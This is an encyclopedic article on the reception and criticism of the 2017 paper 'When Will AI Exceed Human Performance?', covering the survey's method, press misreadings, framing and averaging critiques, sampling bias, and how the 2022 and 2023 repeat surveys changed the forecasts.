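# Reception, criticism and legacy of the 2017 survey paper "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?"

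## The 2016 survey and the attention it drew in 2017

"When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" reports a survey from May and June 2016 in which 352 machine learning researchers estimated when machines would outperform people at particular tasks, at particular jobs and at every kind of work. The paper appeared online in May 2017 and in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR) in 2018. It was among the most discussed papers of 2017. Repeat surveys followed in 2022 and 2023. The 2016 respondents expected machines to manage most of the narrow tasks on the survey's list within ten years, so the predicted dates for a large part of the forecast had passed by the end of 2026.

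### Origin and method

The survey came out of AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the likely course of artificial intelligence. Its researchers Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). That title, shortened to ESPAI, later became the name of the survey series. The first version of the paper lists Salvatier at AI Impacts alone. Grace was at both AI Impacts and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Evans also worked. Dafoe was at the institute and at Yale, and Zhang was in Yale's political science department.

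For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) set out to survey everyone who had published in 2015 at either of two leading machine learning conferences, NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). They contacted 1,634 authors, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation offered payment and did not mention the survey's topic. The survey took about twelve minutes, and each person saw only a random subset of the questions, so the forecast for each narrow task is based on 24 to 52 answers.

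The survey's central term, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meant the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This was a stricter standard than the one in an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which asked about a machine that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. The survey instructed respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Much of the later press coverage omitted the second instruction.

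A smaller group instead answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Respondents also estimated when four occupations, including truck driver and surgeon, could be automated, and when 32 narrower "milestones", such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, would be feasible. A milestone counted as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced labs could build the system in under a year if it chose to.

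The researchers asked about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half estimated how likely the event was within a given number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50 (the fixed-years framing). The fixed-years framing consistently produced later dates, although the two should give the same results.

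Under either framing, each respondent supplied three points. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each respondent's points, then averaged all the curves from both framings into an aggregate forecast. The headline dates are the years when this averaged curve crosses 50%.

### What the respondents forecast

The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. For full automation of labor, the figures were 122 years and 20 years. Because occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet the respondents' 50% forecast for full automation was 77 years later. The paper reported this inconsistency, and critics took it up.

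Nearer dates were more concrete. The table gives a selection, with the dates for jobs rounded to whole years.

| Forecast | Years from 2016 to a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 |
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 8 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 9.6 |
| Truck driver (whole job) | 11 |
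| Compose a US Top 40 song | 11.4 |
| Retail salesperson (whole job) | 15 |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 17.6 |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 33 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 |
| Surgeon (whole job) | 37 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 43.4 |

Twenty of the 32 milestones had a 50% date within ten years.

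Individual respondents disagreed widely. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted a person's date for HLMI, but region did. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave an aggregate forecast of 30 years, and those who had taken it in North America gave 74. The place of the first degree stood in for country of origin, and many of the Asian group were studying or working elsewhere by 2016. The gap also varied with the question. It was about ten years for surgeons and less than six months for truck drivers. (The first version of the paper printed these job figures against the wrong occupations, which gave truck drivers some forty years and surgeons about twenty. The later text of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* has them in the right places.)

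The survey also asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answers were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for "extremely bad", such as human extinction. These add up to only 80% because each median was taken separately. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of HLMI. Nearly half wanted society to give research on reducing the risks of AI a higher priority than it had.

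### Release and reach

Almost a year passed between the fieldwork and the paper. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, apologised for the delay and explained that the team had wanted the results to still be newsworthy for academic publishers, though some publishers turned out to accept papers already posted as preprints. JAIR published the final version, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues' *Viewpoint*, in a special track on AI and society. By then the preprint had already been in the news.

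Attention to the paper is usually measured with data from Altmetric, a company that counts mentions of research papers in news, social media and elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, reports on its page for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that the paper ranked 16th among Altmetric's most discussed articles of 2017. Altmetric had logged 4,708 tweets, 137 news stories and 24 Facebook posts about it by 15 November 2017, when the ranking was fixed, as reported in NISO's *Altmetric Reveals Most-mentioned Articles of 2017* (2017). It was unusual for a technical preprint to appear on such a list. Of the hundred papers, 53 were in medical science, by the count in Times Higher Education's *These are the 10 most popular academic papers of 2017* (2017), and the top-ranked paper was about dietary fat.

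AI Impacts' own list, *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI*, is far shorter, naming 23 outlets, from the BBC to a Finnish technology magazine. Altmetric counted 137 stories, whereas AI Impacts listed outlets it knew of and included reprints in the entry for the original, as when the OECD Forum reposted the BBC's article. The list also omits *The Economist*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI names among the publications that covered the survey. The two counts are therefore compatible, and Altmetric's is the better guide to the survey's reach.

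Neither number is evidence that the forecasts were good. Konkiel (2017) announced the ranking for Altmetric in *Altmetric's Top 100 is here!*, describing it as a list of the research that had attracted the most attention among academics and a wider audience. Tweets mocking the paper add to such a count just as admiring ones do.

### What the press stressed

Most of the articles summarised the findings, and many led with jobs. Business Insider told readers not to "expect to see a human behind the wheel of an 18-wheeler by 2027", in a piece that the World Economic Forum (2017) republished in June. The survey had found a 50% chance that automating the job would be feasible by then. The article presented an even chance as the expected outcome, and treated technical feasibility as if it meant that companies would replace their drivers. Big Think made the same mistakes in its headline, *Here's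 when machines will take your job, as predicted by A.I. gurus*. Business Insider credited the work to Oxford and Yale, and Big Think to Oxford; neither mentioned the group Salvatier worked for. Among the outlets that AI Impacts listed, the South African site 2OceansVibe described the survey more accurately, noting that people might keep some jobs even though machines could do them.

InsideHook also confused the two long-range dates. It reported a 50% chance that machines would outperform people "in nearly every job within 45 years", but 45 years was the respondents' estimate for HLMI, and their estimate for jobs was 122 years. The mistake is understandable, since the paper's abstract gives both dates in one sentence without explaining why they differ.

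Other outlets used the dates to introduce discussions of policy or technology. According to AI Impacts' summary, Newsweek listed many of the shorter-term estimates and then discussed universal basic income as a response to automation. The BBC compared the predictions with the current state of the art and described clothes-folding robots in detail. Daily News and Analysis, an Indian newspaper, argued that the country needed to modernise its jobs before AI made the existing ones obsolete. Coverage also often mentioned the difference between Asian and North American respondents, which Tech Xplore emphasised.

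AI Impacts found that coverage often mentioned the 5% median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome and usually described it as low. The Daily Mail and the Finnish magazine Tekniikan Maailma treated it as relatively good news, and New Scientist found it less alarming than the prospect of major social change. Axios was an exception and emphasized the risks. Grace, by contrast with most of the coverage, wrote on the AI Impacts results page that a group of scientists giving their own project a 5% chance of something close to human extinction was "worthy of special note", though she allowed that it might turn out to be a "misuse of small probabilities". Grace (2017), *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, includes a chart with one column for each of 355 researchers, showing how each had divided the chances.

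The two readings depend on different expectations. A reporter who had heard famous people warn of doom could reasonably find one in twenty a relief, but it is very high compared with the risks people accept from other technologies. The survey did not ask respondents how they had arrived at the figure, so its results could not show which reaction was right. In 2024, news stories reported a similar figure from the same series of surveys under headlines about extinction.

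### Early objections

Some readers rejected the survey's dates as too late or too early. Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that machines would exceed human performance sooner, around 2030 to 2040. *Yet another misguided prediction about AI* (2017), a post on Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems blog, reported his comment and argued that computers of the existing kind would never write good poems, do philosophy or understand mathematics. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, was more welcoming. He thought the sample was "a pretty good cross-section of mainstream opinion in the field" and emphasized how little the respondents agreed with one another.

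MIT Technology Review questioned the 45-year figure in an article that also ran in Robotics Law Journal (2017). It argued that forty years is roughly the length of a working life, so a change further off than that will come after everyone now in the field has retired, and cannot come from any technology today's experts have worked with. A forecast of about forty years may therefore mean little more than that experts do not expect the change to come from anything they know. AI Impacts replied, in one line of its media list, that it had found no evidence for the theory.

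The survey's data mostly support that reply. If people had been marking the end of their own careers, senior researchers should have given nearer dates than junior ones, but seniority made no detectable difference. This is a weak test, because the median respondent had been in the field for only six years and few were likely to be close to retirement. The regional results are stronger evidence. The Asian group's 30 years and the North Americans' 74 don't look like career lengths, and the figure of 45 comes from averaging people who disagreed. Still, the median answer from those who had to name a year for a 50% chance of HLMI was exactly 40 years, so the suspicion had some basis. In *The Maes-Garreau Law*, AI Impacts found support only for a much weakened version of a related idea, that people tend to predict AI within their own lifetimes because they hope it will save them from death.

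### The confusion over Go

Several articles reported a supposed error in the forecasts. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. InsideHook wrote that the researchers had predicted such a win for 2027, and offered this as proof that experts are fallible. Robotics Law Journal wrote that the feat "took two years rather than 12".

The respondents had actually been asked when a machine would defeat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. The question included a comparison: AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee Sedol perhaps 50,000 in his life. AlphaGo had therefore practiced about two thousand times as much as the question allowed, so its victory did not meet the milestone. The 2027 date also doesn't match the published result, since 17.6 years from 2016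 is about 2034. InsideHook also dated the predictions to 2015, the year of the conferences, instead of 2016, the year of the survey. A forecast about simply winning at Go would have made sense in 2015, but by May 2016 AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol.

The paper stated this condition in its label for the milestone, "Go (same training as human)". ZDNet noticed it and explained why AlphaGo's win did not count. The blog Human Cusp, also on AI Impacts' list, cited Go as a case of AI overtaking people much faster than the researchers had predicted.

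## Criticism of the wording, the averaging and the sample

Some objections count against the survey itself, unlike journalists' mistakes about truck drivers and Go. Grace and her colleagues found the most serious one themselves, because they had designed the questions to look for it.

### Tasks and jobs

Full automation of labor should come no later than HLMI, but the respondents dated it much later. On the results page that AI Impacts published, the plain medians for a 50% chance were 40 years for HLMI and 90 years for full automation. (The paper's supplement gives 100 years for full automation.) Among respondents who gave probabilities for set years, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. Respondents dated even the automation of a single job, AI researcher, later than HLMI, with a 50% chance within 50 years.

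AI Impacts described the gap between the 20-year estimates as a factor of a thousand, which exaggerates it. A respondent who writes 0.01% and one who writes 0.1% both mean "practically no chance", yet replacing the first answer with the second would cut the ratio to a hundred. The dates to which respondents gave a 50% chance are a better measure, and asking about jobs slightly more than doubled the wait until those dates.

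Different random groups answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. But random groups from the same population should hold much the same beliefs, so the wording must account for most of the gap between their answers. Grace said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview that people who see the two questions side by side often agree that jobs are a subset of tasks (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *#40 – How well can we actually predict the future?*).

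Grace offered several tentative explanations for the different answers to the task and jobs questions. "Task" may suggest something that takes five minutes, whereas "surgeon" brings to mind many hours of connected work. The jobs question also had people date the automation of four particular occupations, then name one they thought would be among the last to go, before they dated full automation. An AI researcher whom the team interviewed beforehand had predicted that the jobs question would get very different answers. He thought his colleagues took "human level" to mean the level of a person with no special skills, so they could expect human-level machines in 20 years and machines able to do AI research in 60. The survey's definition of HLMI was meant to exclude that reading, but Grace doubted that respondents had read it carefully.

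### Years and probabilities

Answers also depended on whether the question asked for a year or a probability. Respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. These answers can be compared at the same year only because of a typo, as AI Impacts had meant to ask about 50 years. For other events, the two framings also happen to share a year, which allows the same comparison.

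| Event | Years from 2016 | Median chance, fixed-probabilities framing | Median chance, fixed-years framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver (whole job) | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson (whole job) | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon (whole job) | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher (whole job) | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| Full automation of labor | 50 | 10% | 3% |

AI Impacts wrote that the fixed-years framing "universally" produced later dates for these questions. The two framings give the same figure only for truck driving at ten years (50%). For surgeons and AI researchers at 50 years, they differ by 40 percentage points.

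Grace speculated that people like to give low probabilities whenever they can. They can do so when the question gives a year, but when it gives a 90% chance they have to name a year, and one centuries away feels odd. The table fits this guess, since the fixed-years figure is lower in every row.

The effect of the framing was smaller than that of asking about jobs, and Grace put it at about a decade. In the regression in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which also took account of region, gender, citations and seniority, the fixed-probabilities framing made a person's HLMI date about 29% sooner (p = 0.04). Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a report on their own survey of AI researchers, complained that no statistical analysis supported the finding. They seem to have overlooked this regression, though a p-value of 0.04 is fairly weak support.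 The better evidence is that the same effect appeared in the team's earlier pilot studies with workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and again in the 2023 survey.

### What critics and authors made of it

Scott Alexander's June 2017 review on Slate Star Codex also described these framing effects, and at least one reader later cited the review as evidence that expert forecasts of AI are biased. Another critic objected to the abstract's single sentence on the two long-range dates. The critic argued that readers who miss the conflict between the dates will mistake them for reliable expert knowledge, even though the conflict is the main reason to doubt them. The critic also complained that the paper's discussion section defended the experts' foresight.

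The complaint about the abstract is fair, but the one about the discussion is only partly so. The discussion does give reasons for optimism, such as the steady long-run progress of many technologies and the gains from combining many people's forecasts, but it also cites a long study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. The team also acknowledged the problem elsewhere. In a blog summary published on 8 June 2017, within weeks of the preprint, Grace wrote near the top of the findings that asking about specific jobs "massively changes HLMI forecasts".

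Grace's own view moved close to the critics'. In 2018 she told Wiblin that asking machine learning researchers directly for a date was "probably pretty uninformative", and that she would treat the answers as a small amount of evidence. She thought respondents had probably given the questions barely any thought. In the survey, 39% of respondents said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the timing of HLMI in the past. However, she would expect more researchers to notice if HLMI were only a few years off, so she considered many distant answers some evidence against a very near date. In a 2021 interview with the AI researcher Daniel Filan, *10 - AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, she said she would make the inconsistency much more of "a headline finding".

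She also noted that, as far as she knew, older surveys had all asked about something like HLMI and used fixed probabilities. Of the four combinations tried in 2016, that one gives the soonest dates. The comparable 2016 figure is therefore the median for that combination, which the team gave as 2057, rather than the 45-year aggregate. The earlier surveys had medians between 2035 and 2050, so the 2016 respondents were somewhat more cautious, although part of the difference may come from the 2016 survey's stricter definition of HLMI.

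The authors said they had varied the wording on purpose and had no grounds for choosing between the results of the two framings. Earlier AI surveys used fixed probabilities, and psychologists who study forecasting used fixed years. Those psychologists had already documented the gap, but their work gave "no clear guidance" about which framing was more accurate, so the authors averaged the two. Grace told Filan that noisy answers can still be good evidence if the framings vary around some sensible middle, which is a lot to assume with only two framings. The authors did not average the answers for HLMI and full automation, where the inconsistency was larger, and reported them separately.

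The survey also included a third way to estimate when AI would reach human-level performance, which the paper left out. Respondents gave the number of years they had worked in their subfield and the fraction of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time, a method based on an idea of the economist Robin Hanson. If a field had covered 20% of the distance in ten years, the rest would take another 40 at the same pace. Grace recalled that the results were fairly close to the direct HLMI answers, but rose to hundreds of years when she excluded people who were new to their field. The method assumes a steady pace, but about two thirds of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers.

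### How the averaging works

The researchers fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three points, such as a 10% chance by year 15, 50% by year 40 and 90% by year 100. A gamma curve rises smoothly from 0% towards 100%, and has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale. Two numbers are generally too few to make a curve pass through three points, so the researchers chose, for each person, the curve that minimised the sum of the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities.

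They then took the mean of all the curves, year by year. If F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on up to Fₙ(t) are the probabilities that n respondents' curves give for year t, the aggregate forecast is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

If three people put the chance of HLMI by year 40 at 95%, 30% and 20%, the mean is 48% and the median is 30%. The aggregate forecast uses the mean, so it gives HLMI a nearly even chance by year 40, although two of the three think it unlikely by then. If the first person had said 35%, the median would not change, but the mean would drop to 28%. The mean thus gives confident minorities considerable influence. This can be defended, because a person who picked one of the three at random and trusted them would face a 48% chance, and because a small group that expects HLMI soon may know something. But "experts give a 50% chance within 45 years" then describes an average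 of opinions, which may differ from the typical expert's opinion. Respondents in 2016 had little idea how much their opinions varied, and more than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI.

### Which choices move the dates

Tom Adamczewski checked the analysis in detail in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), which AI Impacts published on its own site. He used answers from the 2023 survey, so his numbers don't apply directly to the 2017 paper. His points about method do, because the researchers processed the 2016 and 2023 answers in the same way.

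The gamma curve fit many individuals' answers poorly, but this had little effect on the aggregate forecast. In more than 15% of cases the fit was extremely bad. One respondent had given a 90% chance by year 150, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The cause was the squared-gap rule, which treats a miss of five percentage points near 99% as no worse than the same miss near 50%, even though it is a far larger change of belief near 99%. In the worst fits, the curve matched two of the points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. Adamczewski tried a different error measure, other standard curves and a flexible curve of his own that passes through all three points, but none of these changed the aggregate forecast much.

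The other choices had larger effects. The first two rows of the table follow the original method. The third is Adamczewski's preferred version, in which he pooled the answers about tasks and jobs with equal weight and took the median of the flexible curves.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
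| Full automation of labor, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 26-year move from 2047 to 2073 comes from pooling the two questions, not from using the median. When Adamczewski applied his method to each question separately, the 50% dates hardly differed from those of the original method. The median does change the spread, giving lower probabilities than the mean for early years and higher ones for late years. The date of 2843 illustrates why. For the years around 2100, respondents to the jobs question split into two groups, one giving probabilities near 0% and the other near 100%. For 2500, most considered full automation nearly certain, but the low probabilities given by the remaining doubters still held the mean down.

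Adamczewski rated his confidence that the median improved on the mean as "very low". He chose it largely for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. He also considered the geometric mean of odds, an average that gives more weight to very low and very high probabilities. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is about 5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 1%. He couldn't use it because in nearly every year some respondents' curves are at practically 0% or 100%, and a single such value determines the result.

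He was more confident in his criticism of the presentation. The shaded band around the published aggregate curve shows how precisely the survey measured the average, but a casual reader could mistake it for the range of opinion. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart. In his own version, the middle half of respondents put the probability of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. He also found that seven of 20 articles citing the 2023 survey reported at least one of the two long-range dates. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. This supports the worry about the 2017 abstract, since readers who see two conflicting dates tend to repeat the sooner one.

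AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommended the work and its open-source code. The older analysis required running a set of notebooks in an undocumented order, so outsiders had difficulty reproducing it. A post on the forum LessWrong publicised the results under the title *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. The title is accurate for the 50% date if the reader has heard only the HLMI figure. However, the 80% date moved seven years closer, without any new survey responses.

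### Who answered

About four in five invited researchers did not take part. To test for non-response bias, the team collected public information on 406 respondents (more than the 352 in the paper's headline count) and on a random sample of 399 people who had not replied.

| | Respondents | Non-respondents | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average citations | 2,741 | 4,528 | 0.011 |
| Average years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 | 0.00006 |
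| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% | 0.020 |
| First degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | 0.28 |
| First degree in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% | 0.31 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* described the differences between respondents and non-respondents in citations, seniority, gender and origin as "small", though its own tests found the first three statistically significant. A statistically significant difference can still be small, but these aren't especially small. Respondents had about 40% fewer citations on average and had spent two and a half fewer years in the field, so the survey underrepresented the most established researchers.

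Differences between respondents and non-respondents probably had little effect on the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Neither citations nor seniority predicted a person's answer. Taken at face value, the regression's weak estimates imply that respondents' lower citation counts made the forecast perhaps 2% later and their shorter careers made it perhaps 3% sooner, or about a year each way. Region did predict answers strongly, but the two groups had a similar regional mix. Respondents may still have differed in something the team could not look up, such as interest in the future of AI. Leaving the topic out of the invitation reduced that risk, but people could still quit after seeing the questions.

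Another doubt was whether researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences represented AI researchers in general. In response, the authors cited *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, an early 2017 survey by the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among his 200 AI experts and 2065 among his 101 robotics experts, compared with 2057 in the 2016 survey. The median among non-experts, who had found Walsh's survey through a news article, was 2039.

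Walsh's question differed from the one Grace and colleagues asked, though they described it as "almost identical". It used Müller and Bostrom's older definition of HLMI, which Grace and colleagues had themselves called less demanding. An easier target should have an earlier date, but Walsh's experts gave a slightly later one, so they may have been more cautious than the 2016 respondents. Another possible explanation is the order of his questions. His experts had decided which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation before they reached the question about HLMI, and in 2016 the people who considered occupations first gave much later dates. The agreement between the surveys is reassuring, but it may be partly the result of two differences that offset each other.

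The choice of conference can strongly affect forecasts. In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at two mainstream conferences, ICML and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and at a third devoted to human-level AI. They asked when machines would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, and received 164 complete replies, 45 from the third conference. For the 90% and 99% levels, respondents at the human-level AI conference expected a wait about half as long as the others did, after adjustment for role, region and gender. They were also less uncertain. Walsh had noted a similar problem in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, where the largest group came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, replied at twice the overall rate and gave earlier dates than the rest. The 2016 survey avoided this particular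 bias by sampling NIPS and ICML.

The 2018 survey also suggests that the most striking group difference of 2016, the 44-year gap between Asian and North American respondents, may not reflect a lasting difference between the two regions. At all three levels, respondents living in Asia tended to give later dates than those living in North America, the reverse of the 2016 pattern. However, the 2018 sample was small, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues grouped respondents by where they lived, whereas the 2016 team had grouped them by where they earned their first degree.

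## The repeat surveys of 2022 and 2023 and what they changed

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 and kept almost all of the questions the same. The 2016 answers had depended heavily on wording, so if the questions had changed, nobody could have told how much of any later change in the answers came from researchers changing their minds.

For this reason AI Impacts sets aside a survey from 2019, although Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, helped to run it. Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions and the definition of HLMI. They wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS (the new name of NIPS) or ICML, and 524 took part. The respondents' median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 2%, whereas AI Impacts found 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Researchers may have been briefly less worried in 2019, or the new wording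 may have lowered the number.

### How AI Impacts ran the surveys

In the summer of 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, while the other half were set aside for another survey. Of those contacted, 738 replied (17%). In October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the team wrote to authors from six venues: NeurIPS, ICML, three more conferences and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. About 18,500 of the email addresses worked, and 2,778 people replied (15%). The team offered everyone $50, because a paid pilot group had responded at a much higher rate than an unpaid one. The team collected around 250 estimates for each narrow task, several times as many as in 2016.

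The wider sample alone could have changed the results, so the team compared 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had not. The two groups' 50% dates for HLMI differed by about three months, and their dates for most tasks differed by less than half a year. The largest gap, for full automation of labor, was six years, which is small for a date more than ninety years away.

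Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a preprint released in January 2024. The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, has the same title and covers both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It appeared in JAIR in October 2025 and adds Salvatier as a co-author.

### How the dates moved

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
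| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labor | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an "extremely good" outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want AI safety research to have a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

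(The main text of the JAIR article dates the 2016 forecast for full automation to 2136. Its appendix has 2138, which matches the 122 years in the 2017 paper.)

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year in the six years to 2022, then by thirteen years in about fourteen months. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date as 2059 and changed it to 2060 after small corrections to the code and data. The earlier move is no larger than that correction, but the later one is much too large to be explained by a correction of that size. Among respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing, the average date, with extreme answers trimmed, came about 12 years closer, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 17 years.

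The date by which the aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving changed less, moving from 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey. Respondents in 2023 thus expected HLMI sooner on the whole, but they thought a very early arrival slightly less likely than the 2016 respondents had.

Framing mattered as much as before. In 2023 the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away under the fixed-probabilities framing and 34 years away under the fixed-years framing, a gap larger than the change since 2022. Using one framing in 2022 and the other in 2023 could therefore have exaggerated the shift or hidden it. But even the later 2023 date was closer than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so the shift does not depend on the choice of framing.

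The gap between the forecasts for tasks and jobs also remained, at 104 years in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Grace and colleagues suggested further reasons. Respondents may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. They may also have taken "full automation" to mean that employers had adopted the machines, although the question's wording ruled this out. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without a major disruption. No one has tested these explanations separately, and Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know the cause.

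In 2023, extrapolating from progress in each respondent's own field gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This supports the HLMI date only loosely, because respondents judged progress in single areas, such as speech recognition, and nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do everything.

### Narrow tasks

Forecasts for the 32 original milestones changed much less between 2022 and 2023 than the forecast for HLMI. Respondents dated 21 of the milestones earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. In the fixed-probabilities group, only seven of the changes were statistically significant at the 5% level, all towards earlier dates. Most of the milestones were already expected in less than ten years, so their dates could not move thirteen years earlier, as HLMI's did. Still, the events of 2023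 seem to have changed researchers' views of AI in general more than their views of particular tasks.

Grace and colleagues report that respondents now gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of "the 18 tasks asked in 2016" and earlier dates for three. But the 2016 survey had 32 tasks, and according to the preprint, all 32 carried over with minor edits. Grace and colleagues do not explain in the article why they counted only 18. If the other 14 had all moved earlier, 17 tasks would have earlier dates and 15 would have later ones, so the claim that most tasks moved later is established only for the 18.

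Some of the slippage was also unavoidable, because respondents could not give a date in the past and the team kept every task on the list whether or not they thought AI could already do it. In 2016 the 50% date for winning the World Series of Poker was around the start of 2020, and for folding laundry around the start of 2022. Anyone who answered in October 2023 had to give a later date for each task, even if they believed a lab could already do it.

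Forecasts for some of the distant milestones moved earlier instead. The date for routinely proving publishable theorems moved from about 2059 to 2045. Matching the best Putnam competitors and writing a best-seller had been forecast for around 2050, but in 2023 both were expected within ten years. Among the four occupations, truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon had later dates than in 2016, while AI researcher had an earlier one.

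### Hopes and fears

The median chance respondents gave to an "extremely good" outcome from HLMI halved between 2016 and 2022, while the median for an "extremely bad" one stayed at 5% throughout. But the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Researchers were thus somewhat less worried about HLMI in 2023 than in 2022, even though they expected it thirteen years sooner.

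Support for safety research rose from about half of respondents in 2016 to about 70%, and most of that rise came before ChatGPT's release. The question defined safety research by examples such as making algorithms easier to interpret. In 2023 the team gave half of the respondents an extra example about bias in AI models, in case the original list had put some people off, but the addition made no difference.

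### The dispute over the 5% figure

By 2023 the survey also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question. The median answer was 5% when the cause was AI advances in general, 5% when it was AI advances within 100 years, and 10% when it was humans being unable to control advanced AI. News stories about the January 2024 preprint reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

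These medians are inconsistent, like the answers about tasks and jobs. The median for a catastrophe caused by loss of control was twice the median for one caused by AI advances in general, even though the first is one kind of the second and so cannot be more likely. The mean answer to the general question was 16.2%, far above the median, because a minority gave very high numbers.

Scientific American's article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers, some of whom had been invited to take the survey. Grace replied to most such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025.

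Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to being told to assume that HLMI would be built. Respondents did have to assume this for the question about good and bad outcomes, but not for the three extinction questions, where the median answers were as high or higher. Grace adds that half of the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction.

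Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part and complained that the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. His complaint is fair for two of the three versions of the question, and the third mentions only a loss of control. Grace concedes in the FAQ that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction and how much to permanent disempowerment or something else. She suspects from the written comments that the share for extinction is low. The headlines about AI wiping out humanity therefore went beyond what respondents had said.

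### Who replied

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. The team's comparison of venues does not address this omission, since all six are technical. Mitchell also guessed that busy senior people would ignore the invitation, as she had, and that junior ones would be overrepresented.

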